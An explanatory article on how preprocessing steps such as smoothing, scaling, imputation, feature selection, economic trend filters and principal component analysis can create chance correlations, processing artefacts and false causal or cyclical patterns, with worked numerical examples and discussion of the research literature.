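# How smoothing, preprocessing and high dimensionality create false relationships in machine learning

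## Preprocessing and the kinds of false relationship

Machine learning fits a model, a rule that turns inputs into a prediction, to recorded examples. People rarely fit a model to raw measurements. They first preprocess the data by smoothing out jitter, putting the columns on a common scale, filling gaps, deleting incomplete rows and choosing which columns to keep. Each of these steps changes the numbers the model learns from, and some of the changes create patterns that the raw measurements do not contain. Having many input columns is another source of error, because among thousands of columns unrelated to the outcome, a few will match it closely by luck.

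In *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996) divided knowledge discovery into nine steps. The third removes noise and handles missing values, the fourth reduces the number of variables, and the search for patterns comes only in the seventh. They noted that most earlier research had concentrated on the search, although success in practice also depends on the other steps.

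### From raw measurements to a tested model

Suppose an engineer watches a pump for ten days and wants to predict breakdowns. In the invented table below, each row is one day. The breakdown column is the label, which is the value to predict. It is 1 if the pump broke down the next day and 0 if it did not. Statisticians write n for the number of examples and p for the number of input variables. Here n = 10, and p = 3 because the inputs are temperature, humidity and vibration.

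| Day | Temperature (°C) | Humidity (%) | Vibration (mm/s) | Vibration, smoothed | Breakdown next day | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 2 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 62 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 64 | 40 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 68 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 64 | 60 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 6 | missing | 45 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 68 | 60 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 66 | 45 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 1.36 |
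| 9 | 70 | 50 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 72 | 45 | 11 | – | 1 | – |

The vibration readings fluctuate, so the engineer replaces each one with the average of that day, the day before and the day after. Day 2 becomes (2 + 5 + 2)/3 = 3, and the averaged readings lie exactly on a straight line. An operation that replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values is called a smoother. This one is two-sided because it uses future values; a one-sided smoother uses only present and past values.

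The engineer then scales each column by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range, so that every column runs from 0 to 1 and none dominates because its units are small. A temperature of 66 becomes (66 − 60)/12 = 0.5. The sensor failed on day 6, and the engineer fills the gap with 66, the average of the other nine days. Days 1 and 10 have no smoothed value because each lacks a neighbour on one side, so the engineer deletes those two rows, which leaves n = 8.

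To select features, the engineer computes each input's correlation with the label. The usual coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Over the eight remaining days temperature scores 0.82, humidity 0.19 and smoothed vibration 4/√(42 × 2) = 0.44. The engineer keeps whatever exceeds 0.4, which drops humidity and leaves p = 2. Yet the raw vibration readings for the same eight days have a correlation with the label of exactly 0. Smoothing alone carried vibration past the threshold. It may have uncovered slow wear that daily noise had hidden, or it may have made a relationship out of nothing, and eight days are too few to tell which.

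The model adds the two scaled values and predicts a breakdown when the sum passes a cut-off. The engineer sets the cut-off using days 2 to 7 as training data and keeps days 8 and 9 for the test. A cut-off of 0.86 classifies all six training days correctly. In the test, the model raises a false alarm on day 8 and is right about day 9. A model that does well on its training data and worse on new data has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned peculiarities of the training examples. This is why Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, rule out training performance as an estimate of future performance.

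Two test days are weak evidence for or against the model. Cross-validation gets more evidence from a small table. The engineer could fit the model four times, holding out a different pair of days each time, so that every day is used once for testing.

Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The eight days give 16 pairs, each matching a day before a breakdown with a quiet day. Smoothed vibration is higher on the day before a breakdown in 12 of the 16 pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Raw vibration scores 8 out of 16, counting ties as half, so its AUC is 0.5.

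A row is also not always an independent example. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 examples for predictions about new people. By the same reasoning, ten days of data from one pump don't show how the model would do on other pumps.

### Leakage

The pump test is also flawed because its preprocessing used data from the test days. The smoothed value for day 7 includes the vibration from day 8, a test day. The scaling used the highest values from days 9 and 10, the filled-in temperature used all nine known days, and the feature selection used the test days' labels. The model also couldn't be used in practice as built, since it would need tomorrow's vibration to predict tomorrow's breakdown.

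All of these are leakage, which means building or testing a model with information that would not be available when it makes real predictions. Baygin and colleagues list normalisation and feature selection before the split among its common forms, and stress that leakage can inflate results without misconduct or a defective classifier. Leakage is a fault of procedure, not a kind of relationship. It can inflate the results of a model that has found a real cause as easily as those of one that has found nothing, and sometimes it does no harm. If the engineer had selected features on the six training days alone, the same two columns would have survived, with correlations of 0.90 for temperature and 0.68 for smoothed vibration, but nobody could know that without redoing the work properly.

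### What "spurious correlation" refers to

The usual name for a false relationship is "spurious correlation", and it has never had a single meaning. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, G. Udny Yule's textbook, reports the statistician Karl Pearson's use of it for a product of arithmetic. Take three bones whose lengths are independent of one another and divide two of the lengths by the third. The two ratios now correlate, because they share a denominator. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the standard deviations of the lengths, each relative to its average, the correlation is approximately

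v₃² / √[(v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)],

which equals 0.5 when the three are the same. Pearson also applied the word to something quite different, as Judea Pearl's lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* records: a correlation that appears on mixing groups that show none separately. Pool toddlers with adults, and shoe size will correlate with vocabulary even if the two are unrelated within each group.

Later papers added to the confusion by using "spurious correlation" in different ways. *Challenges of Big Data analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2014) uses it for high sample correlations among unrelated variables, and distinguishes these from real but unintended correlations between inputs and a model's errors. It compares the first kind to seeing two unrelated people who look alike in a big city, and the second to bumping into an acquaintance there. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the machine-learning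 literature, includes both coincidence and outside influences in its definition. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding spurious correlations in text classifiers, uses a broader definition that covers any attribute that changes the probability of a label. This would include even real warning signs, such as a bearing overheating because it is about to fail.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examines 287 papers to find out what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful and in 18% that a human would not use it. (A paper could fall under several headings.) Only 12 papers, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The remedy depends on where a correlation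 came from, which these objections do not identify, so it helps to separate three origins.

A chance correlation appears in a sample but not in the population the sample was drawn from. It usually disappears with more data.

A processing artefact is a pattern that preprocessing created and the raw data do not contain. Collecting more data does not remove it, because the same processing produces the same pattern again. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) reports an example. Human annotators and two automatic systems counted the vocalisations of different speakers in 6,638 audio clips of 15 seconds each. In the human counts, the correlation between the vocalisations of the child under study and those of other children was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. In the automatic counts of the same clips, it was 0.39 for one system and 0.07 for the other.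 When software attributes some of one child's sounds to another, both counts rise in the same clips, which creates a correlation between them.

A non-causal correlation recurs in new data even though changing one variable would not change the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, both of which follow the phase of the moon. Brightness is a fairly good predictor of the tide, but lighting a beach with floodlights would not change the tide. Such a correlation can work well for prediction, but it misleads people who try to change one variable by changing the other. Spurious causation, the false appearance that one variable influences another, can arise from any of the three.

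### Four questions that tell them apart

| Question | Chance correlation | Processing artefact | Non-causal correlation | Real cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pattern in the raw data? | Yes, in this sample | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it recur in a fresh sample processed the same way? | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it recur when the processing cannot see the labels? | Yes, in the same sample | Only if the step that made it ignores the labels | Yes | Yes |
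| Does it survive when someone deliberately changes the supposed cause? | No | No | No | Yes |

Noise can hide a real relationship in a small raw sample, as it may have done with the pump, so a "no" to the question about raw data counts for more when the sample is large. An ordinary test set can miss a processing artefact, as the row on fresh samples shows, because test data put through the same faulty step contain the artefact too, and the model still scores well. Hiding the labels catches only artefacts from steps that use the labels, so it misses those created by smoothing, which doesn't use them.

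Deliberate change is the hardest check to carry out. Bell and Wang observe that most models learn from a static snapshot of the world, in which nobody can intervene. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of the records that AI agents keep of earlier tasks, combines two substitutes. One is the partial correlation between X and Y with a third variable C held fixed:

r(XY·C) = (r(XY) − r(XC) · r(YC)) / √[(1 − r(XC)²)(1 − r(YC)²)].

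If X and Y have a correlation of 0.48, and their correlations with C are 0.8 and 0.6, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.48 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0, so C accounts for the whole relationship. If C was never recorded, the study uses a proxy for it and notes the remaining doubt. The other substitute for an experiment is to edit the dataset to break the suspected path and see whether the correlation disappears. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the edit relies on someone's assumptions about how the data arose.

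In an invented example, a school compares 200 facts about 30 pupils with their exam marks and finds that shoelace colour has a correlation of 0.5 with the marks. This is a chance correlation. It is present in the raw data, but it disappears in the next year's class, and changing the pupils' laces does not change their marks.

A clinic has blood-pressure readings for only half of its patients. The known readings average 135 among both the ill and the healthy. A clerk fills the gaps with values he assumes are typical, 150 for the ill and 120 for the healthy, and the group averages become 142.5 and 127.5. The raw data don't show this difference of 15, but it will recur in every new batch the clerk handles. It disappears if the clerk fills the gaps without seeing the diagnoses, so it is a processing artefact.

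The last case combines two kinds of false relationship. A chain finds that its shops' sales of sunscreen and ice lollies have a correlation of 0.3, because sunny towns buy more of both. An analyst then divides both figures by each shop's floor area, which in this chain is unrelated to sales. If the three quantities vary equally in proportion to their averages, the correlation rises to about 0.65. The raw data contain only the correlation of 0.3, which is non-causal and comes from the sunshine, and the increase is a processing artefact of the division. The questions therefore have to cover the size of a pattern as well as its presence.

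### The older sense of "data mining"

Many false relationships become prominent because someone searched the data for relationships. "Data mining" is now a respectable field, but Crooked Timber's *Data mining* (2004) remarked that the term was praise in marketing departments and a criticism in economics departments, where it implied that the relationships found were spurious. The classic complaint is Michael Lovell's 1983 article. Milton Friedman made an earlier one in his 1940 review of Jan Tinbergen, criticising him for choosing equations "because they yield high coefficients of correlation", as a VoxEU column recalls.

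Hoover and Perez (2000), in *Three attitudes towards data mining*, define data mining as a search over different ways to process or package data so that the final presentation meets certain criteria. This definition covers preprocessing, so an engineer who tries averages of three, five and seven days and reports only the one that predicts best is mining data in the economists' sense. So is an analyst who searches for a convenient control variable. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) shows that a suitably chosen extra variable can make an absent relationship look as statistically significant as the analyst likes.

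The data mining error is to treat the best result of a search through many possibilities as if it were the only one tried. Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, compares this to shooting at a blank wall and then drawing a target around the bullet hole. The bullet would be in the bull's-eye however badly the person shot. With 20 independent tests of relationships that do not exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

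Economists disagree about whether specification search itself is to blame. Hoover and Perez describe one camp that would avoid it or correct every result for it, and another that trusts only findings that hold up across many specifications. They reject both positions, arguing that a true specification need not agree with false alternatives and that intelligent data mining is the only hope of finding real economic relationships by statistical means. Spanos judges a search by how likely the procedure was to expose a mistake. In the 1919 eclipse test of Einstein's theory, astronomers used the same observations to form and to support the hypothesis that the sun's heat had distorted a telescope mirror. This was sound because they had reliable ways to distinguish a distorted mirror from other causes.

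## How smoothing and principal component analysis create waves in random data

In 1927 the statistician Eugen Slutsky published an experiment in which sums of random numbers rose and fell much as an economy does. Many economists were looking for a regular force behind booms and recessions. Henry Moore, for example, had proposed an eight-year weather cycle that affected harvests. Slutsky wanted to know whether chance alone could produce such waves.

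Slutzky (1937), *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, is the expanded English version, with his name spelled differently. He took the last digits of the numbers drawn in a government lottery and calculated moving sums of ten, so the first sum adds digits 1 to 10, the second adds digits 2 to 11, and so on. He then plotted terms 20 to 145 of the result beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two lines ran close together. The match is less remarkable than it looks, because he could choose that stretch from about a thousand terms and he scaled each line separately.

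He also made a comparison that did not depend on choosing a stretch of the series. He summed the sums again, ten at a time, ignored the smallest ripples and measured the 83 rises and falls that remained. The standard deviation of their lengths was 48.6% of the average, compared with 47.0% for 93 business cycles in 12 countries. He chose the cut-off for ripples himself, but waves made from lottery digits could clearly vary in length as much as real business cycles.

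A moving average is a moving sum divided by the number of terms, so it has the same shape as the sum. Economists call the appearance of oscillations in a smoothed random series the Slutsky–Yule effect, because Slutsky and G. Udny Yule discovered it independently (Mahon and Davies, 2009, *The Meaning of Slutsky*).

### Why averaged noise moves in waves

Take independent random numbers x(1), x(2) and so on, each with variance σ², and replace each one with the average of the latest k:

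y(t) = [x(t) + x(t − 1) + … + x(t − k + 1)] / k.

The variance of y is σ²/k. Two averages that lie h steps apart, with h smaller than k, share k − h of their numbers. Each shared number has a weight of 1/k in both averages, so their covariance is (k − h)σ²/k². Dividing this by the variance gives their correlation:

ρ(h) = (k − h)/k = 1 − h/k.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with a delayed copy of itself. The raw random numbers have none, but after a ten-term average the autocorrelation is 0.9 at a lag of one step and 0.5 at a lag of five. For a k-term average, it is zero at lags of k or more because the averages have no numbers in common.

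Each sum of ten digits drops one digit from the previous sum and adds a new one. If a 3 leaves and a 7 enters, the sum rises by 4. The steps are therefore small compared with the series' whole range, and once the series has drifted above its average, it usually takes several steps to return. If the raw numbers follow a bell curve, the chance that two neighbouring values lie on opposite sides of the average is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between them. For independent numbers this chance is one half, so a run on one side lasts two values on average. For ρ = 0.9 it is 0.14, and the average run lasts about seven values.

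The noise can also be treated as a mixture of waves of all lengths, all equally strong. Averaging shrinks the short waves more than the long ones. A ten-term average keeps 90% of the height of a wave 40 steps long, 64% of one 20 steps long and 14% of one 4 steps long. It removes a wave 10 steps long, because every average covers one full rise and fall. The slow waves that remain were already in the noise, but they were no stronger there than the fast ones, and nothing causes them to continue.

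The waves that smoothing creates in random data can look very regular for a while. In a stretch of 240 terms of his doubly summed series, Slutsky subtracted the slowest waves and found that a single wave of fixed length fitted what was left for six periods in a row. An economist with thirty or forty years of data seldom sees more cycles than that. In longer stretches, the regularity broke down and a different rhythm replaced it. When he smoothed a random series heavily and then took differences between neighbouring terms four times, the averaged shape of its waves stayed within 0.02 of a true sine curve. Smoothing had removed the fast waves and differencing had removed the slow ones, leaving only a narrow band of wavelengths.

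Moving sums also occur outside statistics. Slutsky gave the example of a harvest, whose size depends on many days of rainfall. Mahon and Davies describe two readings of his experiment. Business cycles might be a statistical illusion, or random shocks such as inventions and storms might accumulate into real cycles. They think Slutsky favoured the second reading, as did many later economists. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott estimated that random shocks to productivity accounted for 70% of the fluctuations in post-war US growth. Forecasters can use waves that arise from real-world sums because these are in the raw data, whereas waves created by an analyst's software are processing artefacts.

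### Correlations between two smoothed series

A model trained on smoothed columns can mistake a coincidence between two sets of waves for a relationship. The size of the risk follows from the autocorrelations. Give two unrelated series an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their sample correlation is then roughly r = (1/n) Σ x(t)y(t), which is zero on average. Its variance is

(1/n²) Σ Σ ρₓ(s − t) ρᵧ(s − t),

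where s and t each run over all n time points. When n is much larger than k, each lag h that matters occurs about n times in this double sum, so

Var(r) ≈ (1/n) Σ ρₓ(h) ρᵧ(h),

where h runs over all lags, negative ones included. Raw noise contributes only at lag zero, so the sum is 1, and with n = 100 the standard deviation of r is 0.10. If both series are ten-term averages, the sum is 1 + 2 × (0.9² + 0.8² + … + 0.1²) = 6.7 and the standard deviation rises to √0.067, or 0.26.

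The usual 5% test assumes a standard deviation of 0.10 for r and reports a relationship when r is outside ±0.196. With a true standard deviation of 0.26, about 45% of unrelated pairs fall outside that range. The table repeats this calculation for other amounts of smoothing, again with n = 100.

| Terms in each average (k) | Sum over lags | Standard deviation of r | False alarms in a nominal 5% test | Equivalent number of independent values |
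|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 1.0 | 0.10 | 5% | 100 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.15 | 18% | 47 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.18 | 29% | 29 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.26 | 45% | 15 |

A longer record makes the false correlations smaller but doesn't lower the false alarm rate. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the correlation between ten-term averages falls to 0.08, but the test's threshold falls by the same factor, so the false alarm rate stays at 45%. To lower it, the analyst has to correct the test for autocorrelation or use the raw values.

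Smoothing only one of the two series leaves the false-alarm rate at 5%, because the other series has no autocorrelation and so every product of the two autocorrelations beyond lag zero is zero. The engineer in the pump example smoothed the vibration readings but not the breakdown labels, so if breakdowns on different days are independent, the formula gives no reason to doubt the result. But with only eight days, correlations between unrelated columns have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the pump's correlation of 0.44 is unremarkable.

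The waves in each smoothed series are an artefact of the smoothing. Smoothing also enlarges chance correlations between series, and a table with thousands of smoothed columns contains so many pairs that some are likely to be strongly correlated by chance.

### Yule's nonsense correlations

Slutsky's paper cites Yule's 1926 paper on why time series sometimes show "nonsense-correlations". These arise between series that trend or wander, even without smoothing. Two quantities that both grow steadily for fifty years will have a correlation near 1, whatever causes the growth.

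A random walk can produce the same effect without a steady trend. Each value is the previous value plus a new random step. Unlike a moving sum, which drops each number after k steps, a random walk keeps them all, so it has no fixed level to return to. The standard deviation of the correlation between two unrelated random walks stays near 0.5 whether they have a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. The threshold of the usual test shrinks as the walks get longer, so the false-alarm rate climbs towards 100%.

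Replacing each value by its change since the previous one eliminates false correlations between random walks, because the changes are the independent steps. It also reduces false correlations in smoothed noise. The change in a k-term average is [x(t) − x(t − k)]/k, whose only autocorrelation is −0.5 at lag k. The sum over lags is 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, and with n = 100 the false-alarm rate drops from 45% to about 11%.

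### The dispute over the Hodrick–Prescott filter

Economists who study recessions usually want to remove long-term growth first. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott proposed a way to do this around 1980, and it became the standard method. Their filter splits a series y into a trend g and a cycle y − g by choosing the trend that minimises

Σ [y(t) − g(t)]² + λ Σ {[g(t) − g(t − 1)] − [g(t − 1) − g(t − 2)]}².

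The first sum grows when the trend differs from the data, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes. With λ = 0 the trend is the data themselves, and with a very large λ it is a straight line. For quarterly data, Hodrick and Prescott considered a 5% deviation from trend moderately large, as well as a change of one-eighth of 1% in the quarterly growth rate. Squaring the ratio of these two numbers, (5 ÷ 1/8)², gives the customary λ of 1,600. The resulting cycle is roughly the current value minus a weighted average of the five years on either side, so the filter is a two-sided smoother.

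Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, examined what the filter does to a random walk, since stock prices, exchange rates and many other economic series are hard to distinguish from one. The steps of a random walk have no pattern. The filtered cycle combines past and future steps with weights that depend only on the smoothing parameter λ, so it is predictable from its own past and appears to predict what comes next. This artificial wave is strongest when 1 − cos ω = √(3/(4λ)), where ω is the angle the wave covers in one quarter. For λ = 1,600, the wave lasts about 30 quarters, or seven and a half years, which is within the range economists usually assign to business cycles.

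Hamilton's example with real data used US stock prices and consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. The quarterly changes in each are almost unpredictable from their own past, and spending does not help to predict stocks. After filtering, the past values of each series strongly predict both series. Hamilton concluded that such results "summarize the filter, not the data". He also estimated λ from a range of economic series, under the assumptions that would make the filter the best possible method, and found values around 1 or below. With a λ of 1, the trend barely differs from the data.

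Hamilton's replacement is a regression that predicts each quarterly value from four consecutive values, the latest of them two years old. He treats the prediction as the trend and the error as the cycle. Moura (2022), in a comment also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, showed that this method has a similar defect. For a random walk, the best prediction is the value from eight quarters ago, so the error is the sum of the last eight steps. The error's autocorrelation at a lag of j quarters is (8 − j)/8, which is Slutsky's formula with k = 8 and gives 0.875 at a lag of one quarter. With Hamilton's method, Moura measured one-quarter autocorrelations of 0.89 for stock prices and 0.90 for spending, compared with 0.76 and 0.81 with the Hodrick–Prescott filter. Hamilton's trend also trails the data by two years. Schüler (2018), in *On the cyclical properties of Hamilton's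 regression filter*, found that the method cancels two-year cycles and amplifies cycles longer than a typical business cycle. It cancels two-year cycles for the same reason that a ten-term average removes ten-step waves.

Other replies tested the two methods on artificial data whose true trend and cycle were known. In *Is the Hamilton regression filter really superior to Hodrick–Prescott detrending?*, Franke, Kukacka and Sacht (2024) added a sine wave with a period of nine and a half years to a straight-line trend. The cycle extracted by the Hodrick–Prescott filter had a correlation of 0.975 with the true wave, but only three-fifths of its height. The cycle from Hamilton's filter had about a fifth of the true height and was shifted by a quarter of a cycle. With a little noise added, the correlation with the true cycle was 0.96 for the Hodrick–Prescott filter and 0.24 for Hamilton's. The Hodrick–Prescott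 filter also came closer to the true trend in simulations modelled on US output, and closer still when its smoothing parameter, λ, was seven to twelve times the usual value.

These experiments and Hamilton's measure different errors. Hamilton's random walk contains no separate cycle, so any wave in the output is false. The simulations by Franke and colleagues always contain a cycle, so they favor methods that find one and cannot show how often a method finds a cycle that is absent. Hodrick (2020), in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data*, covered both situations with six kinds of series that imitate US output. Hamilton's method did better on the simple series, including the random walk, and the older filter did better when a slowly changing trend carried a distinct cycle. Hodrick concluded that the choice of method depends on what the analyst already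 believes about the series. An analyst who chooses a method this way cannot then use the filtered cycle as evidence for that belief.

Researchers still use different methods. *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (2025) prefers Hamilton's method because its cycle keeps a stable average and spread even when the raw series is a random walk. *The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes* (2025) describes a "boosted" version of the older filter, which applies the filter repeatedly and can improve the estimated trend. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) compares its own estimates with those from all three methods, and uses the original filter with λ at both 1,600 and 51,200. Such comparisons at least show which features of a cycle depend on the filter.

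### When smoothing recovers a real signal

Smoothing still works well when the signal changes more slowly than the noise. For example, a sine wave with a period of 40 steps and an amplitude of 1 has a correlation of 0.58 with the same wave plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A centred ten-term average of the noisy series keeps 90% of the wave's amplitude and cuts the noise's standard deviation to 1/√10, or about 0.32, which raises the correlation to 0.90. The same average would erase a wave with a period of 10 steps.

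The variance left after smoothing helps to tell the two cases apart. A ten-term average of pure noise has a tenth of the noise's variance, here 0.10. With the 40-step wave present, the smoothed variance is about 0.51. The analyst can estimate the noise variance from the raw series, because the difference between neighbouring values has twice the variance of the noise when the signal changes slowly. If the smoothed series varies much more than this estimate predicts, it contains a slow component. The check assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, so drifting noise would look like a signal.

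### Principal component analysis

Averaging is not the only operation that turns randomness into waves. Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a common way to condense a table with many columns into a few. The analyst subtracts each column's average, picks a weight w for every column so that the squares of the weights add up to 1, and gives each row the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ.

The first principal component is the set of weights whose scores have the largest possible variance. The second has the largest variance among all sets at right angles to the first, which means that the products of matching weights add up to zero. Each later component has the largest variance among all sets at right angles to every earlier one. If C is the covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of every pair of columns, each component w satisfies Cw = μw, so multiplying w by C can change its length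 but not its direction. Such a w is called an eigenvector of C, and μ is its eigenvalue, which here equals the variance of the component's scores.

If the readings from two thermometers on a pump each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the first principal component weights them equally. Its variance is 1.8, or 90% of the total of 2. The second component is proportional to the difference between the readings and has the remaining variance of 0.2. Keeping only the first component reduces the data from two columns to one and loses 10% of the variance.

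Principal components can mislead people who treat them as real causes. PCA maximises variance while keeping the components at right angles to one another, but real causes need not be at right angles. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that the components can miss the factors that generated the data or yield "hallucinated structure". Their main example comes from Shinn's 2023 paper, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which showed that PCA produces oscillations from data that are merely smooth or that contain brief signals shifted in time.

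The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let each row be a recording and each column a moment in time. For smoothed noise, the covariance between two moments depends only on their distance h, so call it c(h). Now try a wave as the set of weights, w(t) = cos(ωt). Multiplying it by the covariance matrix gives

Σ c(h) cos(ω(t + h)) = cos(ωt) × Σ c(h) cos(ωh),

because c(h) is the same for h and −h and the sine terms cancel. The result is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is a principal component and the constant is its variance. This holds exactly if the moments form a closed ring, and approximately in a long recording with two ends.

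In raw noise, c(h) is zero except at h = 0, so every wave has the same variance. After ten-term averaging, a 40-step wave has 8.1 times the variance of a single smoothed value, a 20-step wave has 4.1 times, and a 10-step wave has zero variance. PCA ranks components by variance, so the slowest waves, which the moving average weakens least, come first and appear to be the main patterns in the data.

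Random shifts have the same effect because they also make the covariance between two points depend only on the distance between them. In a blog simulation, Konstantin (2012) made one vector out of 50 random levels, each repeated five times, and built a dataset from 1,000 copies of it, each shifted by a random amount. The leading components were sine and cosine waves, although the original vector was a series of random steps. Similarly, in recordings where each brain cell responds once, at its own time, the components could oscillate even though no cell does.

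PCA of photographs also produces wave patterns, because smoothness in space works like smoothness in time. Climate scientists use PCA on maps of air pressure, and Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) caution in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* that the resulting patterns are distinct from physical processes. Their examples show that the ranking of the patterns can also be fragile. Over the North Atlantic in winter, the second and third patterns account for 14.9% and 11.5% of the variance, and a small change in the data reverses their order. A similar pair in the Southern Hemisphere swapped places in 0% to 93% of simulations, depending on the climate model. Phantom waves are an extreme case of this problem because, on a ring, a sine and a cosine of the same wavelength have exactly equal variance. Any blend of the two is therefore an equally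 good component, and the position of its peaks has no meaning.

### Random walks and the training of neural networks

Researchers also use PCA to plot how a neural network learns. Training slightly changes all of the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, at every step, so it traces a path through a space with one dimension per parameter, often millions in total. PCA reduces this path to two dimensions. Earlier work had found that the first two components hold most of the variance, which could suggest that training follows a simple route.

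Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the plot looks like when there is no route at all. In their basic case every parameter follows its own random walk. If the dimensions far outnumber the steps and the walk is long, component k has a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²).

The variance of a wave in a random walk is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, so the kth principal component explains a share of 6/(π²k²) of the total variance. The factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to 1. The first component explains 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. Together they explain 83% of the variance, even though the walk has thousands of dimensions and no preferred direction.

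After t of n steps, a random walk's position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first component falls steadily from one end of the walk to the other, while the second falls and comes back. Writing c for cos(πt/n), the second is proportional to cos(2πt/n) = 2c² − 1, so a plot of the second component against the first is a parabola. This is one of the Lissajous curves, which a point traces when its horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different frequencies. The turn always comes at the halfway point of the walk, although nothing special happens there, and a viewer can mistake it for a milestone where the process turned back.

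Random walks with thousands of parameters give a predictable PCA plot, even though no single parameter follows the curve. The chance differences average out across the parameters, so the squared distance between any two points on the path is almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them. The shape of the plot depends only on these distances, so every such walk gives nearly the same plot. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. The effect may also appear with fewer dimensions. A reader's comment on *the purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about the effect, puts the first component's share of the variance at 61% or more even when steps far outnumber dimensions. Wide tables of economic data have a related weakness. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn of spurious relationships in PCA even when only a small proportion of the columns wander,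 and only mildly.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared the theory with 150,000 training steps of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, its PCA plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was a larger first component, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. A much simpler image classifier behaved more like a random walk with a constant pull towards a centre.

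ResNet's training was not random, since the finished network classified 71% of test images correctly, which no random walk through its parameters would achieve. But learning networks and random walks both produce smooth curves and a dominant first component, so these features cannot distinguish between them. Sine-shaped components in other data are similarly ambiguous, because real rhythms produce them too. Methods designed to detect rhythms can also mislead. Dyer and Kording note that one of these, jPCA, has found rotations in brain activity where none existed. Running the same analysis on simulated random walks shows how much of a plot would appear even in random data. Any departure from that result still needs support from a measurement that does not rely on PCA.

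*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) includes such a measurement. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a prediction exercise. Each input listed pairs of numbers that followed a hidden rule, and the network had to predict the next answer. The researchers varied the number of training rules from one to more than 32,000, and trained one more network on new rules every time. A network can solve the exercise by memorising the training rules or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for rules that were not used in training.

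Carroll and colleagues ran PCA on the predictions of all the networks together over the course of training. For intermediate numbers of training rules, the paths bent towards the point that represents ridge regression and then turned away towards memorisation. They warn that such a turning point is not necessarily meaningful, citing the random-walk result. They accept theirs as meaningful because the networks' error on new rules, which they measured without PCA, fell and then rose, with its lowest point at about the time the path turned. The turns also came at different times in different networks. With 64 training rules, the error on new rules was lowest after 9,200 of 150,000 steps, and with 128 rules, after 14,700.

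The details of the plot are less reliable than the turn. The plot's two components account for only 27.5% of the variance. The researchers had also saved many more snapshots from early training than from late training, and the curves changed noticeably when they repeated the analysis with snapshots at equal intervals.

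## How processing creates false forecasts and false causes

Smoothing makes noise move in waves, but the raw noise stays unpredictable. A two-sided smoother can make even the raw noise look predictable, because it computes each smoothed value partly from later raw values. Processing that shifts one series in time relative to another can also make one appear to influence the other. Deleting rows can create the same false appearance, even though the remaining values don't change.

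### A perfect forecast of noise

Take independent random numbers x(1), x(2) and so on, and smooth them with a centred three-term average:

s(t) = [x(t − 1) + x(t) + x(t + 1)] / 3.

Rearranging this gives

x(t + 1) = 3s(t) − x(t) − x(t − 1).

A model that receives s(t) and the two latest raw values can therefore calculate the next value exactly. If the raw values are 4 and then 9, and the smoothed value is 5, the next raw value is 3 × 5 − 9 − 4 = 2. A linear regression can find the weights 3, −1 and −1 from a handful of rows and then predict with zero error.

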